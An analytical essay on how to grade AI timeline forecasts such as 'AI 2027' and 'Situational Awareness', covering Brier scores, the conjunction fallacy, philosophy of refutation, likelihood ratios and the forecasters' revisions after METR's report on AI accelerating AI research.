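Graders who score the story as a certainty would give Kokotajlo a perfect mark if AGI arrives in time and the worst possible mark if it doesn't, even though he thought the second outcome was more likely.

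Scoring the story can give different marks to people with identical beliefs. Suppose a second author shared all of Kokotajlo's probabilities but chose to set the story in the median year and called it "AI 2028". If AGI arrived in 2028, a grader who scored the stories would mark the second author right and Kokotajlo wrong. Scoring their probabilities would give both the same result, as it should if the purpose is to find out who understands AI better.

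The difference is smaller for claims the authors thought likely. If they gave each of twenty claims in a story an 80% chance, they would expect sixteen to come true.

| Hits out of 20 | Brier score at 80% each | Brier score if each claim counts as certain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Counting the claims as certain gives a better score only if at least nineteen come true, which has about a 7% chance of happening.

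There is a simple formula for how much this treatment costs the author. If a claim's true probability is *p*, stating *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), and stating 1 has an expected score of 1 − *p*. The gap is

(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)²

The gap is 0.04 for a claim at 80%, and 0.36, nine times as large, for AGI by the end of 2027 at 40%. It is between 0.64 and 0.81 for the goals that the fictional AIs adopt, which Lifland thought perhaps 10% or 20% likely. If a grader has a list of likely claims without probabilities, treating each one as certain is therefore only slightly unfair to the authors. It is much more unfair to treat the title's date and the story's more speculative details that way.

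### Whose probabilities?

A grader who uses the authors' probabilities can look in the supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic. It contains three overall forecasts for a superhuman coder, but none is by Kokotajlo.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80% interval normally leaves out 10% at each end, so FutureSearch's forecasters thought there was about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by some point in 2027. Alexander's label of an "80th percentile fast scenario" implies a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median implies a chance nearer to 40%.

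| Probability of arrival by the end of 2027 | Brier score if it arrives | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

These people were forecasting slightly different things, since a superhuman coder comes before AGI, and Lifland put a year between the two. Even so, *AI 2027*'s contributors didn't agree on a single probability of success that a grader could use. Kokotajlo's figure is the fairest choice for the title's date, because the team based the story on his view. A co-author said that giving one person the final say had seemed better than design by committee, but that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between their views.

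Kokotajlo's figure is also the hardest to interpret. His median of "2028" gives only one point on his probability curve, and a reader can't recover the rest from the story. If he meant January, his probability for the end of 2027 was almost 50%, but if he meant December, it could have been well under 40%.

### The critics of the published model

Some critics doubted that the published probabilities meant much. A computational physicist who read the timelines model's code published the longest critique.

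The simpler version of the model extends METR's time horizon into the future. It starts at 15 minutes, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would speed up in a particular way, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

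At these settings the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The physicist pointed out that this would happen regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needed. Another reader tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original horizon. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

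The nanosecond test especially weakens the defense of the story's date as a mode. If the model would have produced an early peak even for an AI that could do practically nothing, that peak is weak evidence of anything. The median did respond to the change, though less than one might expect.

Other readers objected that the forecasters had chosen many of the model's inputs by intuition, so its curves just stated what they already believed more precisely. One defender didn't think this mattered, because he saw the model as a rough check that the story wasn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought the defender was understating the model's value, since it had moved Kokotajlo's own median by a year.

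Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes, including the graph of time horizons that didn't closely match their model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. But they defended using judgment where no data existed, and thought a flawed model was still better than the alternatives. Lifland agreed that they hadn't said prominently enough in the supplement how much depended on judgment. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared some readers would dismiss the model entirely, though he admitted this could be motivated reasoning. In his revised versions, the median arrival dates for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, and the chance of their arriving by the end of 2027 was still 25% to 40%.

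Criticism of a forecasting model doesn't prevent a grader from scoring its probabilities. A 30% forecast gets the same Brier score whether it came from sound equations or a guess. The criticism matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next forecast. It is also a reason to score the forecasters' overall forecasts instead of the model's raw output. Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028 in April 2025, but his own median was 2030, partly because he thought the models might be wrong.

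A grader can treat the story's computing figures as close to what the authors expected, but not its date for superhuman AI. Lifland said on AXRP that the team put its computing power forecasts straight into the scenario, where such figures were easy to change. Changing the dates would have been far more work, so the timelines supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning.

### The case for scoring the story

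Far more people know the story than know the intervals in its supplements. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland said the team had hoped a scenario would feel more real and urgent to a wide audience than an abstract argument. If the team wanted the story to move readers, it's fair to check whether the story was right.

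*AI 2027* also invites graders to score its story. Its front page says that concrete predictions, with public disagreement from others, "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, they compared real events with the story's path and described their effort to fill the story with falsifiable predictions. They didn't calculate a Brier score for anyone's probabilities.

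There was a practical reason to score the story. Most of its sentences have no probability, and most of the milestones that do have one may not be settled for years. A grader who scored only the stated probabilities would have had almost nothing to do in early 2026, and would never score the protest in Washington or the merging of China's AI companies.

The most serious worry is that authors will choose whichever grading standard suits them. The launch announcement in Astral Codex Ten introduced Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with the sentence "He got it all right", followed by a list of exceptions. Alexander was praising the story's accuracy, and he didn't ask what probabilities Kokotajlo had given its events. It would be inconsistent to praise one story for matching events and then excuse another for missing them because its authors never thought it likely.

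The scoring rules show how much an author could gain from such a switch. Suppose the author honestly believes in a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If a grader always uses the probability, the author can expect a Brier score of

0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24

If the author can wait for the outcome, point to the story when AGI arrives, and point to the footnote when it doesn't, the expected score falls to

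0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096

The author can improve the expected score further, to 0.0015, by falsely writing 5% in the footnote instead of 40%, because the footnote counts only when the story doesn't come true. The best strategy under this arrangement is to tell a dramatic story and say in a footnote that it won't happen.

*AI 2027* didn't do this. Kokotajlo's stated median was only a year later than the story, and he published it before the outcome was known. But a grader still needs to apply one rule to both successes and failures. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported in late November that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If he is right, the title will look prophetic, but his probability from April 2025 will score about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%.

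### Why a story can't just list the likeliest events

A writer could try to remove the conflict by making the story match the probabilities, with the most likely event at every step. This doesn't work, as Lifland's example of a wild event with a 3% chance each month shows. A writer who goes month by month always leaves the event out, but over two years the chances are as follows:

| Number of wild events in 24 months | Chance |
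|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One | 36% |
| Two or more | 16% |

If each of 24 months has an independent 3% chance of a wild event, a story with no such events is slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the period being calm. But a story with one wild event is much less likely to be true. The chance that exactly one occurs, and in the month the writer picked, is 0.03 × 0.97²³, or 1.5%, so the calm story is about 32 times as likely. The writer must also choose the event, perhaps a war over Taiwan or the arrest of a chief executive, which reduces the probability further.

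Checking claims one at a time hides this problem. Suppose a story covers 24 months and includes no war, but a real war breaks out in month 14. If a grader checks each month for wild events, the story is right about 23 of the 24 months and scores 96%, even though it missed the most important event. A story with a war in month 9 would be wrong about months 9 and 14 and score 92%. This is a harsher version of the double penalty in weather forecasting, because the missing event may change everything after it.

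One AI safety researcher who reviewed the scenario when it came out predicted that it would look too fast in hindsight, because surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. He wished the authors had warned about this more visibly.

Graders can avoid penalizing realistic surprises if the author explains what those surprises stand for. For example, an author could write that a fictional war represents any large shock to the chip supply, and give a 52% chance of at least one such shock over the scenario's two years. Graders can then score the probability and treat the war as an illustration. Without such a note, they have to mark the war as a miss if no war happens, because otherwise an author could call any wrong detail an illustration.

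### Why detail makes a story convincing

Readers don't lower their probability estimates with each added detail, although the arithmetic requires it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 when they tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations.

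The second possibility is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But the analysts' typical estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14% for a suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, and they had trouble imagining one without it.

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, but warned against using them to judge probabilities. *AI 2027* contains many links like the one between Poland and the suspension. For example, China steals Agent-2, which intensifies the arms race, which makes OpenBrain reluctant to slow down. A reckless race with a theft can't be more likely than a reckless race for any reason, but each event makes the next seem natural, so a reader may think the race is more likely because of the theft.

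The authors' warnings probably don't cancel this effect completely. One commenter thought that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either no chance or a certainty. If so, a vivid scenario moves some of them from dismissing the disaster to expecting it, whatever warnings the footnotes contain.

This gives graders a reason to measure what readers took from the text, as Lehner and colleagues did with intelligence reports. Suppose a typical reader finished *AI 2027* believing there was an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the reader's belief gets a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.16 for an author who believed the chance was 40%. The 0.48 difference comes from a failure of communication, and scoring the story's events or the authors' probabilities wouldn't reveal it.

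### What each score measures

Suppose AGI arrives in mid-2028. Someone grading the story would find its date too early, and could use the size of the error to judge whether events were following the same path more slowly. Someone grading the probabilities would find Kokotajlo's median almost exactly right and Lifland's three years too late. A survey might show that many readers had expected AGI by 2027 and had stopped listening to the authors in early 2028.

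All of these results could be correct, and which one matters depends on the decision being made. An official deciding whether to rely on Kokotajlo's next forecast should look at his probabilities, since the official will be using those. A company using the scenario as a plan needs to know how closely events matched the story, including the sequence and the parts without probabilities. The survey would be most useful to the authors when they choose the title of their next scenario.

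## When does a missed prediction refute a forecast?

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the prediction was wrong. A miss can also count against the scenario's dates, the causal model behind the story, or the forecasters' skill, and this miss affects each differently.

In the causal model of *AI 2027*, AIs become good at coding, take over AI research, and so speed up their own improvement until they surpass people at everything. Half a year of slow progress on one programming test is hardly evidence against that model. It does suggest that the dates were too early, because the later steps depend on better coding. It is weak evidence about the authors' skill, because other forecasters made the same mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed to a survey whose respondents had expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when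 the actual score was 81%. The respondents also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, while the scenario's figure for the top company was nearly right.

Misses on small details count for even less against the causal model. On AXRP, Lifland agreed with his interviewer that the team had tried to get the most important points right, and that many of the very concrete details were unlikely. This is reasonable, since any real future will contain unlikely details too. But he said it in August 2026, after the scenario was published, so a grader should check that a detail is minor before excusing it. The theft of Agent-2, for instance, is not minor, because much of the later plot depends on it.

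### Popper, Duhem and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would expect to fail if we didn't believe the theory. His best-known example was Einstein's claim that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a particular amount. Astronomers measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse, and a different result could have refuted the theory. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with psychological theories that could explain whatever a person did.

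The claim "The scenario was right, only slower" can't be refuted until somebody names a speed, because any amount of progress fits it. If the named speed is 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff should begin in late 2027, so a takeoff in early 2027 or no takeoff by 2030 would count against the claim.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the beliefs behind it was wrong. An astronomer who predicts a planet's position relies on the law of gravity and on beliefs about the telescope and the other planets. If the planet appears somewhere else, at least one of these beliefs is false, but the observation alone doesn't show which.

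"Only slower" implies that the scenario was wrong only about speed. At the start of 2026, AI seemed to be accelerating AI research much less than the scenario had predicted. The evidence at the time fit two explanations. The acceleration might come later, or slow experiments might limit it permanently. A delay would leave the causal model intact, but a permanent bottleneck would remove the feedback loop that leads to superintelligence.

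Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* tries to identify which part of a similar forecast was wrong. Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need, and had a median of about 2053. That now looks much too late, but the biological comparisons, the strangest part of the model, seemed to have held up well. Someone who looked only at the date might have rejected them too. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added a term for AI improving itself, which moved the median to 2043. Leaving out self-improvement couldn't explain the error, though, because it had barely begun to have effects. The post therefore turned to a report card that checked the model's inputs against data from 2020 to 2025.

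Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, accepted that scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. He judged these changes by whether the revised theory predicted anything new that turned out to be true. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers suggested an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one.

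The 65% figure from February 2026 was a respectable repair in Lakatos's sense, because it implied new dates that could turn out wrong, including an automated coder in 2028. It hasn't done well since. By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace, and in November they concluded that AI was speeding up AI research more than the original story had predicted, so on that measure the original scenario was a better forecast than the repaired one.

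### What is one miss worth?

A likelihood ratio measures how much damage a miss does. It is the probability of the miss under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and it tells a grader how far to shift the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the miss if progress is fast / chance if progress is slow)

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is a good example of the view that AI will progress more slowly. Its author thought *AI 2027* was "way off" and imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, then realized that the gloating wouldn't count without public predictions. Two of those predictions were that by the end of 2027 people would still use the word "superintelligence" for something in the future, and that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving".

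The 60% in the table is based on the assumption that, when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 40%. The other probabilities are invented.

| What we see at the end of 2027 | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Likelihood ratio | Belief in fast progress, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |
| AI isn't meaningfully speeding up AI research | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

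If 2027 ends without AGI, the skeptic who wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* will have little reason to celebrate, because both sides thought that outcome more likely than not. A member of the *AI 2027* team made this point in a reply, saying that the whole team also expected AGI after 2027 and asking by what date the skeptic thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The miss would still be fairly weak evidence against the much shorter timelines the team gave in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, someone who gave their view a 50% chance of being right should lower that to somewhere between 27% and 41%.

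The prediction about self-improvement is a far better test because the two sides disagree about it so strongly. It can also count in favor of fast progress, by a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1, if AI is meaningfully speeding up AI research. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that the skeptic will be wrong about this, though there is plenty of room to argue about what counts as "meaningfully".

### Adding up many misses

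Suppose a claim has a 41% chance of failing if progress is fast and a 69% chance if it is slow. One such miss has a ratio of 0.59 and is easy to dismiss. Five independent misses of this kind have a combined ratio of 0.59⁵, or about 0.07, which is stronger evidence against fast progress than the single dramatic miss in the table. A reader who waits for one decisive failure could therefore overlook stronger evidence from several minor ones.

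The product has to include hits as well as misses, because multiplying only the misses would make any long enough forecast look refuted. Each hit on such a claim has a ratio of 0.59 / 0.31, or 1.9, so three misses and two hits come to about 0.76, which is close to no evidence.

The five misses are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a year can be slow or normal for AI as a whole. In a slow year each claim fails with a probability of 90%, and in a normal year with a probability of 20%. The fast side gives a slow year a 30% chance and the slow side gives it 70%. These numbers produce the same 41% and 69% for each claim. But if all five fail, the correct combined ratio is

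(0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵) / (0.7 × 0.9⁵ + 0.3 × 0.2⁵) = 0.43

The first miss alone brings the ratio down to 0.59, and the next four lower it only to 0.43, because they only confirm that the year was slow. Multiplying the five as if they were independent would put the odds against the fast side at about 13 to 1, when they should be a little over 2 to 1. Grading *AI 2027* carries this risk, since a single disappointing summer could have held back both benchmark scores and company valuations.

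### "Roughly on track"

Lifland and Kokotajlo used a looser test of whether events are "roughly on track, or are veering off in a different direction entirely", and set no threshold for what counts as veering off.

The forecasters listed some figures to watch. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026, and the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. But they didn't say what value of any of these would make them abandon the scenario. For coding, the target also depends on which of their models a grader uses. A typical path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026 in the April 2025 model, and about a year in the newer one. An actual horizon of three work weeks at that date would be on schedule under the April 2025 model but about 17 times too short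 under the newer one.

A sensible test would be whether events happened for different reasons or in a different order than forecast, since a change of speed can't explain either. The race between American companies may be a case of this. The authors found a smaller lead than they had given OpenBrain, and slower progress doesn't explain the difference.

One reader of the February grading thought the scenario was also wrong about secrecy. The reader had expected the leading company to withhold its best model for at least four months, but customers seemed to be getting the best coding agents after about one month. Within two weeks of the grading, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally, and in April it announced the model without releasing it to the public. So a difference between the scenario and reality that looked structural in February had partly disappeared by spring.

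Without a threshold, people can also reach opposite verdicts by choosing different measures. The blog Second Thoughts gave most weight to AI's acceleration of AI research, which was at only 17% of the predicted level, and complained that the overall figure of 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. A reply pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. If the causal model is what matters, the blog chose the better measure, which is also the one on which the authors reversed their verdict in November.

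Lifland and Kokotajlo had warned in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027. They expected the evidence then to look fairly similar whether or not takeoff was coming in 2027, so a missing sign could do little to refute it. The disagreement in November suggests they were right. The team thought that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company could dismiss all its human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance a little below 50%, and Tadepalli thought superintelligence that year unlikely.

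### How the authors changed their minds

If the authors move their dates whenever events contradict the scenario, the changes might be protecting it from refutation. Since publication, they have moved their dates both earlier and later.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | AGI in 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI in December 2030 | AGI in January 2035 |
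| April 2026 | Automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Automated coder moves from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The dates up to April 2026 are medians, and the milestones differ, so readers can compare only the direction of the changes across the whole table.

The delays in 2025 had identifiable causes. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 because of corrections to the timelines model and METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen decent arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AIs completing eight-hour tasks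 half the time by August. AIs had not reached that level by then. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, so progress was faster than before but slower than those arguments had suggested. This result counted against both very fast progress and a return to the old trend.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model published with the scenario. An important reason was that the new model predicted a smaller AI speedup of research before coding was fully automated.

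In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought the dates forward again, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. So roughly a third of his 18-month change came from a judgment about what an automated coder needs, which is harder for an outsider to check than a measured trend.

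Some respected researchers at AI companies still expected automated research soon, and the update also counted this as weak evidence for an automated coder by 2029. It argued that if nobody at the companies had expected one by then, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did must count slightly in its favor. This reasoning is sound, and it offers a general check on revisions. A forecaster who shortens a timeline on seeing some evidence should be willing to lengthen it on seeing the opposite.

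There is some evidence that the authors revised their forecasts too slowly. A forecaster who has fully absorbed the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, but Kokotajlo moved his forecast later three times in a row (in August 2025, November 2025 and January 2026) and then earlier three times in a row. If each direction were a coin flip, six revisions would show at most one reversal 19% of the time, so this evidence is weak. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about forecasters in general. He thought many of the people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting earlier failures to update, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

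### The surprise of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7 from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. This was a bad miss for the model, and it concerned the same assumption that had helped to push the dates back in December 2025.

How strongly the miss counts against the August model depends on how far we trust METR's measurement. Suppose a rival model had given a speedup this large a 40% chance. If METR's figure is exact, the evidence favors the rival by at least 10 to 1. But suppose METR's methods would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the speedup is real and 15% of the time if it isn't. The estimate then had about an 18% chance under the August model and 41% under the rival, so the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1.

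There are good reasons to allow for error. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of Anthropic's overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution is only about 1.3.

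Tadepalli questioned whether AI could be helping researchers enough to explain a speedup of about 1.6 through labor alone. AI would have to make them work roughly seven times faster, and Tadepalli calculated that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades, their answers implied a figure of about 1.3. This gives some reason to doubt the high estimate, but it isn't conclusive, because the survey was done at a different company and asked what people would give up to avoid going back to an older model.

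The team also hadn't worked out which part of its model was wrong, and called its analysis highly preliminary. One of its new forecasts kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. It's hard to put much weight on this result, because the model gave what happened such a low probability that the few simulations that fit may fit for the wrong reasons. Requiring the simulations to also match a speedup of 1.2 in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations that didn't rely on the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and they support the new forecast better.

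Other people shortened their timelines too. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. But many of the forecasters who changed their minds that month were responding to the same METR report. If that report is wrong, their forecasts are probably wrong too, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

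### Tracking the evidence or protecting a thesis?

The authors seem to have revised their dates in response to evidence, though sometimes late. In 2025 they repeatedly moved away from the year in their title, which somewhat hurt their reputations. A team only protecting its story would have had no reason to do that.

The causal model has changed much less. Through all these revisions, the forecasters kept the view that once AI automates AI research, it will improve quickly until it surpasses people at everything. Lakatos would call this view the core and would not object to their keeping it, but moving a date from 2028 to 2030 and back to 2027 doesn't test it.

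Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the evidence about dates from the evidence about this core. He thought the report strongly supported an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately supported an intelligence explosion afterward. An explosion requires that better AI provides more research labor, that more labor increases the total research effort even if computing power stays the same, and that more effort produces better AI. Davidson saw strong new evidence for the first of these, but only a little for the second. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which ruled out the most extreme views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still matter later.

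Tadepalli went further and argued that METR's report provides no evidence about the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. People who doubt that step often think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and faster progress inside an AI company doesn't address that objection. Tadepalli seems right, since a skeptic could accept every number in the report and still reject the second half of *AI 2027*.

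A critic who said in January 2026 that the SWE-bench prediction had failed would still be right. But if the critic had also called the scenario refuted, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI was by then December 2030, Lifland's was January 2035, and AI had barely accelerated research, they would have had to retract that by November. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January forecasts held up no better. If AGI does arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast will have been more accurate than the one he made with nine more months of evidence.

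Verdicts flip this easily partly because a small change in a growth rate can move an arrival date a long way. If an automated coder is ten doublings away, it will arrive in 55 months with Kokotajlo's old doubling time of 5.5 months, but in 40 months with his new one of 4 months. A similar change could overturn the November forecasts. Mowshowitz advised readers to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving then.

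### The scorecards of "Situational Awareness"

Graders of another forecast tried to say in advance what would change their verdicts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the essay counts "orders of magnitude", or tenfold increases, in the computing power and efficiency behind AI. The essay projects half an order of magnitude a year from more computing power and another half from better algorithms, plus gains from using models better. It projects that these will add up by 2027 to a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

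The most careful evaluation, from June 2025, compared these numbers with public data. It found the overall pace roughly right, though the largest training clusters and AI revenue were behind the forecast. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) covered more of the essay, but Claude did the substantive analysis and Google's Gemini criticized it, and Harris said the 2025 audit looked more thorough. In March 2026 Harris reported that AGI by 2027 had looked implausible six months earlier and had since become more credible. A skeptical verdict on this essay would thus have become outdated on about the same schedule as one on *AI 2027*.

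Harris also found that AI revenue was $60 billion a year by the most generous count, while the essay had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026. The essay has revenue doubling every six months, so a company on schedule would have been at about $71 billion in late March. At $60 billion, revenue was less than two months behind. The roughly $25 billion that OpenAI was earning by spring was about nine months behind. Either way, the miss is evidence against the predicted date but barely weakens the essay's argument.

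Edison (2026) graded eight predictions in *Situational Awareness* at the two-year mark. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The post mentions the revenue shortfall but doesn't count it among the eight, which makes the tally look better than it should. The post is also partly AI-written and draws on both earlier evaluations, so its agreement with them adds little evidence.

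The only prediction Edison graded "wrong" was that open-source AI would fade and leave the United States with a lasting advantage. Open models were only about three to six months behind proprietary ones. Edison argued that the miss also weakened the essay's case for locking down AI companies, which assumes that secrets stay secret. One reader thought the miss was less clear because the best models were still proprietary, and Edison conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

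The post promises to state what would flip each verdict, but it does so for only four of the eight:

| Prediction | Verdict in June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates | On track | Wrong if, by the end of 2026, AI can't do most entry-level knowledge work without human cleanup |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the predicted rate | On track | Wrong if the next generation falls over one order of magnitude short, or a major company gives up on scaling |
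| Open-source AI fades | Wrong | Open if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations, or if open models turn out to depend on copying that companies then block |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | Wrong if AI hasn't automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by January 1, 2028 |

The condition on computing power and algorithms is the best of these. Individual models in the 2025 audit were within about half an order of magnitude of the predicted line, so a shortfall of a full order of magnitude would be hard to dismiss as noise. At the essay's rate, that shortfall would put progress about a year behind the forecast.

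The condition on AGI is the weakest, because Edison hadn't yet defined "meaningful fraction" and asked readers for suggestions. It also treats Aschenbrenner's prediction as more definite than it was. He wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", which could have been true when he wrote it even if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2028.

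## How can grading disputes be settled before the outcome is known?

Edison can still define the "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering that would decide the prediction about AGI. Defining it now would be fairer than waiting until January 2028, because nobody yet knows which definition would help Aschenbrenner. Others have tried to settle such disputes early by writing tests, asking survey questions instead of telling a story, giving ranges of dates, or letting someone else judge.

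### Writing a test for someone else's prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but a grader can't determine from either phrase what to check.

Late that year, Ryan Greenblatt wrote a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. From Amodei's descriptions he inferred that powerful AI could do three things:

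- carry on AI research with virtually no human help, about as fast as people would or faster
- do virtually all the remote work of scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, but allowed six to be charitable. His test doesn't settle the case where AI can automate AI research but still fails at most office jobs. He treated automating AI research as the minimum, so that ability would probably decide the grade.

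Anthropic hadn't given a probability either. It wrote "we expect" in one document and "could" in another. Greenblatt assumed that it meant about 50%, and gave 6% himself. With those probabilities, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives by July. Greenblatt's will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

Greenblatt also wanted signs that people could check before the deadline. Amodei had already predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this was a poor measure, although it was numerical, because Anthropic's employees reported that AI was making them only 20% to 40% faster when it probably wrote most of their code. To get better signs, he compressed the events of *AI 2027* into about 60% of the original time, which put powerful AI in March 2027.

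| Date | What should happen if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

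Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the first row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast. He also wrote down how he would change his mind, which is harder to fudge than a promise to keep an open mind. For example, if June 2026 matched the table, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%.

The deadline is now about seven months away, and the evidence is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by spring, AIs were completing software projects that would take people months or years, if the AIs could easily check their own work. In the short timeline, nothing like this happens until the autumn. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%. But the tasks in the table are ordinary ones picked at random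 inside an AI company, and AIs were much worse at those.

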